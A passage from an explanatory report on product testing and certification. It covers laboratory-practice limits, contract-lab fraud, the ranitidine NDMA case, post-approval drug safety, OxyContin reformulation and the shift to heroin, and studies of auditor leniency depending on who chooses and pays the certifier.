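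Two of the industry studies of BPA included a positive control, a group of animals given a substance known to cause the effect being tested for. The substance had no effect, so the experiments could not have detected harm from BPA either. Another study used a strain of rat that responds to a synthetic oestrogen only at 50 micrograms or more per kilogram of body weight a day, while women taking it as a contraceptive get about 0.3. A laboratory could keep perfect records of such a study and still learn almost nothing about the effects of low doses.

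*Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* defends the regulators. It argues that companies do not choose their methods freely, because they use internationally agreed tests that many laboratories have already tried on the same substances. GLP adds adequate group sizes, checks on the identity and purity of the doses, and raw data that a regulator can audit and reinterpret. Few academic laboratories offer all of these. Myers and colleagues reply that academic work has to survive peer review and attempts at replication, which contract studies seldom face.

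Both sides have an interest, since many of the critics had done the academic research that the regulators set aside. But the critics are right that GLP cannot make an insensitive test sensitive. An agreed method is a good guide to the harms its designers had in mind, but detecting other harms may require newer methods. In 2023 the European authority cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, after reviewing a much wider range of studies.

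Animal studies are also limited by their size. If 50 rats receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 3/50, or 6%, and that figure applies only to healthy rats of one strain on one diet. Good records let a regulator rely on the results from the 50 rats, but they don't show how the drug will affect patients who are old, pregnant or taking four other medicines, or what will happen in the off-label uses that doctors find later.

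### Contract laboratories since GLP

Fraud has continued under the rules. The FDA Group, a consultancy, summarised a recent FDA warning letter to a GLP laboratory whose records contained impossible timestamps and information staff had created after the event. The quality unit had caught none of it. The laboratory stated in its final reports that the unit had reviewed everything, but only three of 63 studies from 2023 and 2024 had any record of a raw-data audit. This may be an extreme case, but inadequate quality-unit audits were among the failings the FDA cited most often in fiscal 2024.

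The unit is separate from the study staff, but the same employer pays both. Outside inspectors cannot easily make up for a unit that does nothing, because they examine so few studies. If six of the 63 studies had been false and an inspector had picked three at random, the chance of picking at least one false study would have been 26%.

Failures at one laboratory can affect products from more than one company, as happened with Synapse Labs, a contract laboratory in Pune, India. It ran bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active ingredient into the blood, at the same rate, as the original. These studies use human volunteers, so they come under a parallel set of rules, Good Clinical Practice. Spain's medicines agency inspected the laboratory and alerted the European Medicines Agency (EMA), according to a European Commission statement republished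 by IEU Monitoring (2024). EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) reports that the inspection found irregularities in the study data and inadequate documentation and computer systems. In December 2023 the EMA recommended suspending the generics that lacked other evidence of bioequivalence, and it confirmed the recommendation in March 2024 after some of the companies appealed.

ECA Academy's *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs* reports that more than 400 products had relied on Synapse's studies. Some kept their approval because other data showed they were equivalent. National authorities could postpone the suspension of critical medicines for up to two years, and the company had one year to supply new data. Some patients could therefore keep taking drugs whose evidence the regulator had rejected, which was probably better than going without.

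American regulators faced the same choice after misconduct at another contract laboratory, Cetero, and moved more slowly. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* found that almost three years after the discovery, the FDA had received the required new submissions for only 53 drugs. The EMA had withdrawn seven Cetero-tested medicines. Neither agency could quickly replace the missing evidence, because new studies take time and only the companies could pay for them. IBT had left regulators with the same problem. When many makers use one laboratory, a single fraud can undermine hundreds of approvals, and the regulator may not be able to withdraw them all.

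### Valisure and the heartburn drug

Valisure, an online pharmacy in Connecticut, ran laboratory tests on the medicines it sold, without payment from their makers. In September 2019 it told the FDA it had found NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in ranitidine, the heartburn drug best known as Zantac. Its main results were above two million nanograms per tablet, while the FDA's acceptable limit was 96 nanograms a day.

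Valisure's equipment had heated the samples to 130°C, and the FDA objected that the heat itself was turning ranitidine into NDMA. The agency tested tablets with a cooler method and, as Potts wrote for the medical site Consultant360, found only low levels. Simply running ranitidine known to be free of NDMA through the same procedure could have exposed the problem, because any NDMA detected would have come from the procedure.

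Further tests undid that reassurance by showing that NDMA builds up in ranitidine over time even in normal storage, and faster when the drug is warm. On 1 April 2020 the FDA asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine products immediately. Citeline's *US FDA Requests Ranitidine Removal But Also Encourages Research For Stable Formulations* credits third-party testing with the storage finding, and adds that the ingredient remained approved, so companies could try to make a stable version.

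Valisure was wrong about the amount of NDMA in a tablet, but it was right that the drug could produce it. The FDA's first results were accurate for the tablets it tested but were of little use for judging older ones. In a hypothetical example, a tablet leaves the factory with 30 nanograms of NDMA and passes easily. If the amount doubles every six months in a warm bathroom cabinet, the tablet contains 120 nanograms after a year and exceeds the limit.

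Valisure also had a commercial interest, since it marketed itself on its testing and an alarming result was good publicity. Its independence from the maker removed one source of bias but not this one, and it did not validate the method. A regulator would have missed the problem if it had ignored outside laboratories, but if it had accepted their numbers without checking them, it would have told patients that each tablet contained more than 20,000 times the daily limit.

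Manufacturers had tested ranitidine's stability for decades, but those tests measured only a list of specified substances, which did not include NDMA. By 2020 the FDA could not tell which boxes were safe. Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Removes Ranitidine Products from Market* (2020) quotes the agency's explanation that many samples had acceptable levels, but that it did not know how, or for how long, people had stored the product. Once someone suspects that storage is the problem, a laboratory can reproduce the conditions by keeping tablets in a warm cabinet for long enough. Testing the tablets cannot show which patients will take them, for what illness, or with which other drugs.

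## Drug safety data gathered after approval

Medicine has unusually good records of what happens when people use a product that has passed its tests. Prescription records show how far doctors go beyond a drug's approved label, and hospitals, insurers and regulators record much of the harm. Researchers can compare these records to estimate how much use falls outside the testing and how much harm the testing missed, which nobody can do for products such as stepladders.

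### Risks that appear after approval

Most trials supporting an FDA approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 2,000. If 1,000 people take it in a trial, there is a 61% chance that none of them will have liver failure. If a million people later take the drug, about 500 will. A six-month trial of any size will also miss a harm that takes a year to develop.

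In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) measured how often new risks are found after a drug is approved. They studied all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They followed the drugs until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. A drug had a "safety event" if it was withdrawn for safety reasons, or if the FDA added a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or issued a public safety communication about it. Of the 222 drugs, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

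Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals; the rest were 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. An event does not necessarily mean that the testing failed. The company may have missed something it could have caught, but the reaction may also be too rare for any affordable trial to find, or doctors may have started giving the drug to frailer patients. Downing told Pharmacy Times that the count showed the FDA was taking its duty to monitor drugs seriously, though many patients take a drug before its risks become clear. He acknowledged in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs* (Brennan, 2017) that the study cannot show whether the FDA finds the right number of problems. A drug without an event may be safe, or it may have had few users and little scrutiny.

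Psychiatric drugs had events at 3.8 times the rate of the comparison group. Drugs with accelerated approval, which lets a company start selling on early signs of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. Drugs approved close to a review deadline also had more events.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a newer count, reports a much higher rate than Downing and colleagues did, but it also counts any new entry in the label's "warnings and precautions" section, which they left out. Of the 52 cancer drugs it covers from 2011 to 2020, 69% had a safety action, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Six drugs received a new boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication and two were withdrawn, so at most 12 drugs, or 23%, had a safety action under the narrower definition.

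### How much prescribing goes beyond the label

*Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making* explains that doctors often have little choice but to prescribe off-label for children, because companies have tested many drugs only on adults. Trials have usually excluded pregnant women as well.

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, made the best-known estimate of how common off-label prescribing is. They used a 2001 survey in which, according to Dartmouth (2006), 3,500 doctors reported on their patients for two consecutive workdays each quarter. For 160 common drugs, they classed each pairing of drug and diagnosis as approved, off-label with strong scientific support, or off-label with little or none. About 150 million of an estimated 725 million uses a year, or 21%, were off-label, and 73% of those had little or no scientific support.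 For psychiatric drugs, 96% of off-label uses had little or no support.

The newest American figure is similar, but it depends heavily on how researchers match a drug to an illness. In *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025) analysed 1.6 million prescriptions households reported in a national survey from 2016 to 2021. If a drug counts as on-label whenever the patient has any condition on its label, 25% of prescriptions were off-label. If the label must include the condition the household linked to the prescription, the share rises to about 44%. For example, gabapentin is approved for some forms of epilepsy but not for back pain. If a patient with one of those forms takes it for back pain, the prescription is on-label under the first rule and off-label under the second.

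The same study classed 54% of prescriptions as contraindicated, meaning the patient had a condition for which the drug's risk is supposed to outweigh any benefit. That figure is hard to believe for ordinary medical practice. The study's drug database probably lists many minor cautions as contraindications, and errors in its list of approved uses would also affect the off-label figures.

In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, Eguale and colleagues (2016) relied less on guesswork about why drugs were prescribed, because the Quebec clinics' electronic record let doctors enter the reason for each prescription. Healio (2015) reported that 11.8% of 151,305 new prescriptions were off-label, and that 81% of those lacked strong evidence. Estimates of off-label use therefore range from about one prescription in nine to nearly one in two. Even the lowest is far too high for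 a regulator to treat off-label use as rare.

### Whether off-label use does more harm

The Quebec record also showed when doctors stopped a drug because it had harmed the patient, which happened 3,484 times among 46,021 adults who received prescriptions from 2005 to 2009. Eguale and colleagues found 12.5 of these events per 10,000 person-months of on-label use and 19.7 per 10,000 person-months of off-label use. A person-month is one patient taking one drug for one month. At face value, the difference is one extra adverse event a year for every 116 patients on an off-label drug.

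After adjustment for differences between patients, off-label use had a 44% higher rate of adverse drug events than approved use. The rate was 54% higher for off-label uses without strong evidence. For those with strong evidence it was 10% higher, with a 95% interval from 12% lower to 38% higher, so there may have been no increase. This suggests that safety depends on whether somebody has studied the use, and that a good study outside the approval process may protect patients about as well as a label.

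No adjustment can fully correct the comparison. Doctors often try an off-label drug after the approved ones have failed, as *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* notes, so these patients may be sicker or react badly to drugs in general. Patients in Quebec who took eight or more drugs had over five times the risk of those who took one or two, according to McGill University's *BEWARE*. Doctors may also stop an off-label drug sooner when a patient complains, which would inflate the count.

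*Safety of Off-Label Pharmacological Treatment in Pediatric Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, an Italian study of 230 children, most of them with epilepsy or psychiatric illness, found that off-label prescriptions led to adverse reactions about as often as on-label ones (13.0% and 13.4%). However, the study was too small to rule out an increase as large as the one in Quebec.

### Testing how attractive a drug is to abuse

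Doctors usually prescribe drugs off-label to help a patient, but some people take medicines to get high. Before a new drug is approved, laboratories try to estimate how attractive it will be to those people.

Chemists first check whether the drug acts on the same receptors in the brain as known drugs of abuse. Researchers then see whether rats will press a lever to receive it. They may also train rats to press one lever after a dose of morphine and another after salt water, and see which lever the rats choose after the new drug. Finally, experienced recreational users take the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse on different days, without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like each on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The results help the government decide how tightly to control the drug.

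If a tablet is meant to resist abuse, technicians also crush, grind, heat and freeze it, soak it in solvents, and measure how much of the drug comes out. Volunteers may then snort the crushed tablet and rate it. These tests can show that tampering has become harder and less rewarding, but not what a dependent user will do instead, because the volunteers choose only among the drugs in the study.

OxyContin, a painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, shows why regulators want safety data gathered after approval. Each tablet released oxycodone, an opioid, over 12 hours. According to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018), FDA officials at first believed that slow release would make the drug less attractive to abusers, and the original label said so. Purdue made the claim central to its marketing. But anyone who crushed or chewed a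 tablet got the whole 12-hour dose at once, and the largest tablets held up to 24 times as much opioid as a typical pill. In 2007 Purdue pleaded guilty to misleading users about the risk of addiction, which led to a $600 million settlement.

### What happened when OxyContin became harder to crush

In August 2010 Purdue stopped supplying the old OxyContin tablet to pharmacies and replaced it with one made with a tough, plastic-like polymer. The new tablet is hard to break into powder, and in water it turns into a thick gel that is difficult to draw into a syringe. People could still swallow too many, and some defeated the tablet by baking, freezing or soaking it. Even so, self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014.

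Over the same four years, the US death rate from heroin more than tripled. Other things changed around 2010 as well, including a crackdown on Florida clinics that sold opioids freely, so the timing alone does not prove that the tablet was responsible. Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. Their basic model is

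deaths(s, t) = a(s) + b(t) + d(t) × M(s),

where deaths(s, t) is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s in year t, and M(s) is the percentage of the state's people who misused OxyContin between 2004 and 2009. The term a(s) absorbs lasting differences between states, and b(t) absorbs anything that affected the whole country in a given year, such as cheaper heroin. That leaves d(t), the extra deaths, relative to 2009, that go with each additional percentage point of earlier misuse.

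Before 2010, d(t) was close to zero every year, so heroin deaths followed the same trend in states with much OxyContin misuse as in states with little. It rose abruptly after the change and kept growing through 2013. By then, each percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000, in a version of the model that also controlled for state policies. Misuse ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, so the predicted increase was about 2.2 deaths per 100,000 larger in Rhode Island than in Illinois.

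The result held up under several checks. Excluding Florida hardly changed it. Earlier misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths once the model included OxyContin misuse, and local heroin prices had not tracked OxyContin misuse. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new tablet accounted for as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. That estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because it requires projecting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

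They found no net fall in overdose deaths from all drugs, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Three years is also a short time. The new tablet may have kept some people from starting, even if it did little for those who were already dependent.

Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, found that many users had moved to Opana ER, a similar painkiller that was still easy to crush, before they turned to heroin. By January 2012, growth in Opana ER use had offset about 41% of the fall in OxyContin use. Its maker, Endo, released a crush-resistant version that February, and heroin deaths then rose again in states where Opana ER had been popular. Some of the increase in heroin deaths that earlier studies attributed to OxyContin alone therefore occurred among people who had first switched to Opana ER.

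People who misused Opana ER had mostly snorted the old tablet, but many injected the new one, and FDA (2017) linked this to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. The agency knew before the new tablet went on sale that people could still dissolve it in water and inject it. Partly for that reason, it refused to let Endo advertise the tablet as abuse-deterrent, but it approved the tablet because it met the ordinary standards. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to take it off the market, the first time the agency had sought to remove an opioid painkiller because of the consequences of abuse.

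People dependent on opioids have a strong reason to find another supply when one is blocked. Safer hair dryers did not cause this kind of substitution, because nobody wants an electric shock. When a misuse gives people something they want, a certifier that blocks it has to count the harm from whatever they turn to next. Anyone who counted only deaths involving OxyContin could have judged the new tablet a clear success.

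In September 2020 most of the FDA's outside advisers concluded that the new OxyContin tablet had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting of the drug but not overall opioid abuse or overdoses, The Hospitalist (2020) reported. Purdue described the change as a meaningful incremental improvement. Its reach was limited because abuse-deterrent tablets made up only 2% of US opioid prescriptions, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Revamped OxyContin hasn't curbed abuse and overdoses, experts say* (2020).

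### Reports and databases

Regulators first hear of many drug problems through spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect that a drug has caused harm. These reports cost little to collect and can describe harm nobody thought to look for, but most adverse reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median underreporting rate of 94%.

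Regulators cannot simply scale up the number of reports, however, because publicity changes the reporting rate, as it did with PIP's breast implants. The reports also lack a denominator, the total number of people who took the drug. Sixty reports suggest a much higher rate of harm if 10,000 people took the drug than if 10 million did. Most collections of AI incidents also lack a denominator.

Databases of medical records show how many people took a drug, the denominator needed to calculate how often a harm occurs among them. The FDA's Sentinel system, which Congress called for in 2007, uses the records of insurers and health systems covering many millions of Americans. These organisations keep their own data. The FDA sends each of them the same computer program, and they run it on their records and return the totals.

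The FDA used a pilot version of Sentinel to investigate dabigatran, a blood thinner it approved in 2010, after receiving many reports of serious bleeding. It compared new users with people starting warfarin, the older drug, and announced in 2012 that bleeding rates did not appear to be higher with dabigatran. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding with an unfamiliar drug. A later FDA study of Medicare patients, which adjusted for more differences between the groups, found that dabigatran users had more bleeding in the gut, which the first comparison had missed, but fewer strokes and deaths.

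Sentinel also captures only events that leave a medical or insurance record. It can track a patient who takes a prescribed opioid and ends up in hospital, but not somebody who buys a neighbour's tablets and dies at home.

### Required studies that arrive late

When existing records cannot answer a question, the FDA can order the company to run a study. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of 110 drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 had at least one required study when they were approved.

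Companies often fall behind on the follow-up studies they owe. Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 on 614 such studies for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years after approval, the companies had completed just over half and had yet to start about a fifth. A drug already on sale earns money whether or not its maker finishes the study, and the FDA is reluctant to withdraw a drug over a missed deadline when patients rely on it.

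Delay made the required opioid studies less useful. At the 2020 meeting on OxyContin, advisers discussed four required studies of a tablet that had been on sale for ten years. In May 2025 the advisers met again to consider two required studies of patients who took opioids long term. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2025), they thought the studies were well conducted but saw few truly new findings. The data were five to six years old, and doctors had since changed how they prescribed opioids.

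Even a study finished on time can add little. South Korea has long required companies to follow patients after a drug is approved, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 of the resulting studies. In the 22 that measured effectiveness, the results never differed significantly from those of the drug's earlier trials. None of the 24 had a comparison group, so they were poorly suited to showing whether a drug had caused a particular harm.

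### Changing the label or restricting the drug

Once regulators are convinced of a risk, the easiest response is to change the label. People may not act on the new label, as with the warnings on hair dryers. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a study of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, in which new labelling and other policies did not reduce prescribing for unsupported uses.

A stronger tool is to restrict who can obtain the drug. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects around 1960. When the FDA approved it in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, it required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Doctors soon prescribed thalidomide mainly for cancer, a use the FDA did not approve until 2006. The safeguards protected those patients too, because they applied to everyone who received the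 drug.

Restrictions of this kind work best when the regulator knows the hazard, even if it cannot predict the use. They also keep some patients from drugs they need. For decades, Americans could get clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can dangerously lower white blood cell counts, only if they had regular blood tests. The FDA ended the compulsory programme in 2025 because it had decided that the label's warnings were enough and that the paperwork was making the drug harder to obtain.

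## Experiments and market studies on who pays the certifier

To measure how lenient paid certifiers are, researchers need someone with no reason to please the maker to repeat the certifiers' measurements. A team of economists arranged this in the Indian state of Gujarat and also changed who chose and paid the auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the air and wastewater. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor could lose its licence for filing false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost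 roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half, 233 plants, moved to a new arrangement with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
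- **Central payment.** A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

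Near the end, the colleges also made surprise measurements at some plants that had kept the old arrangement. The auditors there did not know this might happen, so the results show how the ordinary system worked.

The audit system worked badly. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, while the colleges found that 59% did. In a narrow band just under the limit fell 73% of the auditors' readings, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Plants doing only enough to comply can't explain this difference, because the colleges would have found the same cluster. The auditors even recorded some very clean plants as narrow passes, perhaps because that was cheaper than measuring.

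Across all pollutants, 44.3% of the colleges' readings at these plants were over the limit, but only 15.5% of the auditors' were, so auditors falsely passed about 29% of all readings. The new arrangement cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

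About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new arrangement polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Nearly all of the improvement was in wastewater. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many of them still exceeded it. This fits how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

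The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the reduction, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the limits before.

### Why the parts cannot be separated

Every plant in the treatment group got all the reforms together, and 473 plants were too few to test each reform separately. Some of the reforms might not work alone anyway. Paying auditors from a pool doesn't stop a plant from looking for a lenient auditor if it can still choose one. Without back-checks, an auditor paid a higher fee can keep the extra money without doing more work. An auditor assigned at random still can't afford to take the measurements if the fee is too low.

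Two findings suggest what individual parts of the treatment did. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, at the start of the second year, the pollution they reported at plants in the treatment group immediately rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Surprise back-checks may have had a separate effect, because auditors who had just had one at an ordinary plant then reported more accurately at such plants. Neither finding comes from random assignment, so something else could have changed at the same time.

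The package acted on both sides of the honesty condition from the theory of certification. Random assignment removed most of the gain from leniency, since a plant could not rehire an auditor as a reward. Back-checks raised the chance of exposure. If each plant's report has a 20% chance of a check, an auditor who falsifies ten of them faces a probability of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89,

or 89%, that at least one false report will be checked.

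Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than two years. The results also depend on the regulator, because a plant has little reason to clean up after an honest report if nobody will act on it.

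### Competition among car testers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state sets the price of a test, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the years researchers studied, so garages can compete by passing cars but not by charging less. An owner whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage may lose repair work worth far more than the test.

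Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 through 2010. They compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, after accounting for the neighbourhood and each car's mileage, age, make and model. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this means that about one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor to open near an isolated station had about three times the average effect.

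Nobody retested these cars, so the study's evidence of cheating comes from the pattern of results. Some stations test only the vehicles of their own city government, university or utility and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Competition raised the pass rate of cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but had almost no effect on newer cars, which were harder to pass fraudulently. During a test, the mechanic reads fault codes stored in the car's computer. A dishonest mechanic can erase the codes beforehand, but the computer must then repeat a series of self-checks, and the car fails if too many are unfinished. The older cars could pass with two unfinished checks, while newer cars could have only one. Innocent explanations, such as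 better mechanics in busy areas, would not easily account for why competition affected only the older cars' pass rate appreciably.

New stations responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established stations did. The new stations had few regular customers and could not offer a low introductory price, and 40% closed in their first year. These findings support the prediction of Strausz's model that competition makes honest certification harder to sustain. They also suggest that governments that open a certification market to new firms should watch those firms most closely.

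New York State inspected its stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010, sometimes undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Pass rates were still higher where stations faced more competition, so a moderate risk of punishment was evidently not enough to prevent this.

In a related study, *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder looked at what happened when a state tightened its limits. More than half of the cars that the change should have put at risk of failing passed straight away, and owners could hardly have repaired that many so quickly. Pierce and Snyder also found a sudden drop in the number of results at the legal limit, much like the pattern in the Gujarat auditors' reports.

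### Who pays for factory audits

Clothing and toy brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories, and KiK relied on auditors for this in Karachi. For *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill obtained one of the largest auditing companies' records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. They mainly compared audits of the same factory at different times, to control for lasting differences between factories.

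An average audit reported 6.5 violations. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported about 5.9, 8% fewer than when the brand paid. The brand usually decided who would pay, and interviews suggested that it did not base this decision on the factory's past performance, so the difference probably reflects who paid.

This effect is much smaller than the distortion in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brand had usually ordered the audit, regardless of who paid, so the factory had less freedom to choose its auditor. The company was also large and had a reputation to lose. But Short and colleagues had no second measurement of each factory, so they could compare how strict auditors were but not count the violations they all missed.

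Written reports may also leave out the worst findings. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails. If this happens often, the number of violations in a report is a poor measure of how many the auditor found.

### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Rating agencies once earned their money by selling ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

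*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used this gap as a natural experiment. It compared S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 with Moody's ratings of the same bonds, using Moody's as the benchmark. A change in the economy that improved every bond would raise both ratings and leave the difference between them unchanged.

Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterward they rose until they matched. The average rise was equivalent to moving about one bond in five up a full rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved its issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because the bond was likely to bring in a high fee or because its credit quality was low.

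S&P's higher ratings after the switch were not necessarily worse, however, since it might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) compared ratings with later defaults and found that agencies became more accurate and timely predictors once issuers paid, relative to agencies that investors paid. The higher ratings may therefore have reflected better information, perhaps because companies tell more to an agency they have hired.

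Both studies could be right. Payment may give an agency better information about most companies and also tempt it to favour the ones that pay most. S&P raised its ratings only for certain bonds, which suggests favouritism, but better information could also explain this because risky companies may have the most to disclose. Default records are a better test of accuracy than comparing agencies' ratings, because investors care whether a company pays its debts.

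Research on more recent ratings offers some support for the worry about payment. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Bennett and colleagues cite work by Becker and Milbourn, who found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts that S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government for contributing to the financial crisis by inflating ratings of mortgage-backed securities.

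Returning to payment by investors would create a different conflict of interest. An investor who owns a company's bonds would want them rated highly, while one betting against the company would want a low rating. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) indicates that paying investors' preferences can bias ratings. The bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who would scrutinise the rating.

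### Company fees and drug-review deadlines

Since 1992, the FDA has also taken fees from drug companies to help fund its reviews of their products, and in return it has worked to deadlines. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Congress shortened the standard review time to 10 months in 1997 and kept a six-month limit for priority drugs. Critics said the law made the agency too dependent on the industry.

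A drug company has much less influence over the FDA than a Gujarat plant had over its auditor, because it cannot take its application to a rival American regulator and owes the application fee whether or not the drug is approved. The FDA is therefore mainly under pressure to decide quickly.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) used approval times for new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to test whether the deadlines had affected safety. After the fee law, approvals bunched up in the weeks before a deadline. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a later boxed warning were 4.4 times as high.

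Those figures are very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% interval for withdrawals runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true effect might be small or very large. FDA staff also disputed the data behind the estimates. But Downing and colleagues later studied a partly overlapping set of drugs and found more safety events among those approved close to a deadline, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

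The reason for the pattern is less clear. Reviewers in a hurry may overlook a danger or drop a question they would otherwise have pursued. Alternatively, drugs with doubtful evidence may take longest to review, which would push their decisions close to the deadline. In that case, an extra month might not have changed the decision.

Defenders of the fees reply that slow reviews also kill people. The average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a new drug saves 1,000 lives a year, approving it 14 months sooner saves about 1,170 more people. But the number of patients harmed by a hasty approval depends on how many people take the drug before the danger is discovered. An odds ratio gives neither total, so the study cannot show whether the law prevented more deaths than it caused.

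The evidence is also more informative about deadlines than about fees. Congress could have paid for the extra reviewers from taxes and still imposed deadlines, or taken the companies' money without promising speed. Certifiers face a similar choice, because a client waiting to launch a product would want a quick answer even if somebody else paid for the test.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

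Who chooses the certifier may matter more than who pays, although changing who pays has received the most attention. In New York and under the old system in Gujarat, customers chose and paid the certifier and could take their business elsewhere, and the evidence of leniency was clear. In the factory audits, the brand usually kept control, and having the supplier pay had a modest effect. The comparison is only suggestive because the industries and countries differ. An experiment could settle the question by assigning auditors at random in every group and varying only who pays.

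In 2008 the New York attorney general secured an agreement that rating agencies would collect their fees in advance, the remedy Bolton and colleagues favour. But a client can still take its next bond to another agency. None of the market studies measured the agreement's effects.

Independent back-checks have better support. They were part of the only package that researchers have tested by random assignment, and they reveal the size of the problem as well as discouraging it. They require a second team that has no stake in the result and a quantity that this team can measure soon after the first. Soot from a chimney is easy to remeasure, but a judgement about whether a design is safe enough can't be checked this way, because two honest engineers may disagree.

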